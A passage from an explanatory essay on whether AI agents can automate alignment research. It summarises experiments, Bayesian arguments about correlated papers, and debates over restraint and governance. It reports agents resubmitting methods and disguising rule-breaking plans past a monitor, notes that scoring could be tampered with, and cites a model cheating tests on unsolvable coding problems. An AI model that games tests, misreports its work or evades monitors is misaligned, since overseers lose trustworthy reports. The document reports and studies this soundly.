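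*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an early version of this, in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research and proposing and testing training methods. Each test allowed about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could see one another's results, but weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

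For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 closes half the gap. They combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is 0 if any share is 0, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on some tests and ignoring the others. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general ability.

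The agents made progress on all ten problems. In every case, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is modest evidence that lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. People couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so owed something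 to luck.

Another of their experiments comes closer to Carlsmith's plan, because the AI doing the research worked on a model slightly more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already had some training related to alignment. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The experiment tested only a very small step up in capability, on problems that people already knew how to measure.

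It also produced some cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. Most were unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score, but a few agents tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the cheating affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. But they point out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined system could tamper with the scoring.

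### Research that people cannot check

The agents in these experiments had a score to improve, but part of alignment research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about that part in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a programme in which each generation of AI helps to judge whether the next is safe, and argue that it could end with people confidently deploying a dangerous system, even if no AI involved had tried to deceive them.

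Someone eventually has to decide what the experiments imply about a new system, and human judgement on such matters is unreliable. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Models already misrepresent their work on some hard tasks. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding problems that had no solution, the model tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time.

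Even ten correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they are treated as independent when they are not. Suppose the chance that a new system is secretly working against people starts at 50 per cent, and each paper reports a result twice as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2^10 to 1, and the chance of danger falls to about 0.1 per cent. If instead all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the results are worthless, the chance of danger is about 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. That is about 50 times higher than if the papers were independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden connections of this kind between papers to be common when copies of one model do most of the research.

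In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave the idea up after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Being wrong for decades did little harm. But an overconfident judgement about a powerful AI system could lead people to deploy it before anyone had found the mistake, so the single-try objection also applies to the research itself.

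Carlsmith agrees that this kind of research is unusually hard to evaluate, but he thinks experiments can contribute more than pessimists allow. Relativity, for example, was a great conceptual advance, and people could still test its predictions. He adds that people don't have to fully understand a superintelligence themselves if trustworthy AIs doing the research understand it. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that people still need grounds for trusting those AIs. They suggest breaking hard judgements into easier ones and learning to predict when skill at tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't, though both approaches still face open problems.

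The disagreement affects how long the work would take. If a quarter of the 20 years of work consists of judgements that AI can't speed up, and AI triples the speed of the rest, the total is 5 + 15 / 3 = 10 years, not about 7. However fast AI did the rest, the total couldn't fall below 5 years.

Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. They worry that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In the earlier formula, k would then be smaller than m, but it has to be more than twice as large.

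Shah is more hopeful because he sees most alignment research as ordinary machine learning that deals with the problems of the next few models. AI that speeds up other machine learning research should therefore speed up alignment research about as much, if developers are willing to spend the computing power. If he is right, alignment research would only need to keep pace with new models, not clear a 20-year backlog before a deadline. The results of Chen and colleagues fit his view for failures that people can already measure. Nobody has comparable evidence for the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

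### Holding back while the work continues

Carlsmith thinks developers will have to restrain themselves even if AI can do the research, because doing it all in a hurry while AI capabilities were growing explosively would be extremely dangerous. He doubts the world could sustain a long global pause. A shorter pause could still decide the outcome, as the two-year halt does in the table. Successful automation would also reduce the restraint needed, since the safety work would take less time.

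In 2019 Shah thought that developers were unlikely to race ahead without regard for safety, because an AI catastrophe would destroy whoever caused it, whereas a country can use nuclear weapons to threaten its rivals. He also didn't expect a race with a clear finish line, because the first human-level AI would probably not give its owner a decisive advantage. This reasoning applies only to developers who know that a system is dangerous. Others may sincerely believe a mistaken safety assessment, and the argument of Bowkis and colleagues implies that there could be many of them.

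Public promises are a weak form of restraint. Shah told 80,000 Hours that companies can get out of their commitments when they want to. His example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. The first version described much of its content as commitments, but later versions replaced much of that language with weaker wording. Anthropic released a third version after the interview, which mostly dropped the term "commitment".

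Shah approved of the weaker wording because the best course of action changes as research advances. A few years earlier, people had wanted to include more writing about alignment in training data so that AI could help with the research. Many now want to remove it, partly so that a misaligned system would know less about the safeguards against it. A company that had committed to the first policy would be stuck with a mistake. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when the company would rather continue, and a company that can revise all its promises can drop that one too. Shah would put more effort into independent evaluators who know a company well and can publish what they find. They could tell outsiders that a system is dangerous, but someone else would need the power to stop it.

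Shah expects safety research to go roughly as fast as AI development but doubts that governance will, because it requires different skills and the people who do it may not want to use AI. People could therefore find a solution to alignment and still have no way to make every developer use it. Shah named slow governance as one of the two problems he would work on if he had to change careers.

People could also keep the formal power to stop but no longer know when to use it. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could carry on with alignment research while people check the results and step in only if they find a problem, which would let people contribute to safety without slowing the work down. But in the later stages that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people are more like a funding body that reads reports from the projects it funds. Some of the arguments in those reports may be too hard for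 any human to follow, so people could miss a reason to halt the research.

### Decisions that can wait

Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI system whose goals are so good that people could safely let it shape the whole future without ever correcting it. Carlsmith does not think anyone should be trying to build one now, because it would need almost exactly the right goals and people could not undo a mistake. He would rather people took advice from AI systems that safely follow instructions, including on whether ever to build a sovereign.

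Waiting is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe during the wait is low enough. Suppose people who handed over the future today would have a 60 per cent chance of choosing a good system, and 20 more years of research would raise this to 90 per cent. If waiting carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of surviving the wait and then choosing well is 0.99^20 × 0.9, or about 74 per cent, so waiting is better. If the yearly risk is 3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.97^20 × 0.9, or about 49 per cent, so choosing now is better.

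Besides building a sovereign, people could make other lasting commitments too early. A government could give an AI system control of its army, or a company could release AI systems that copy themselves and settle where nobody can reach them. These might look like ordinary decisions at the time, and a slow takeoff gives people more years to make one. So the yearly risk of waiting has to include them, along with the risk that an existing system turns on people.

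A non-maximiser design can lower part of that yearly risk. If it brought the total down from 3 per cent to 1, waiting would become the better choice in this example, even if the design contributed nothing to alignment research. The benefit would depend on people doing that research during the 20 years, because otherwise their chance of choosing well would still be 60 per cent at the end.
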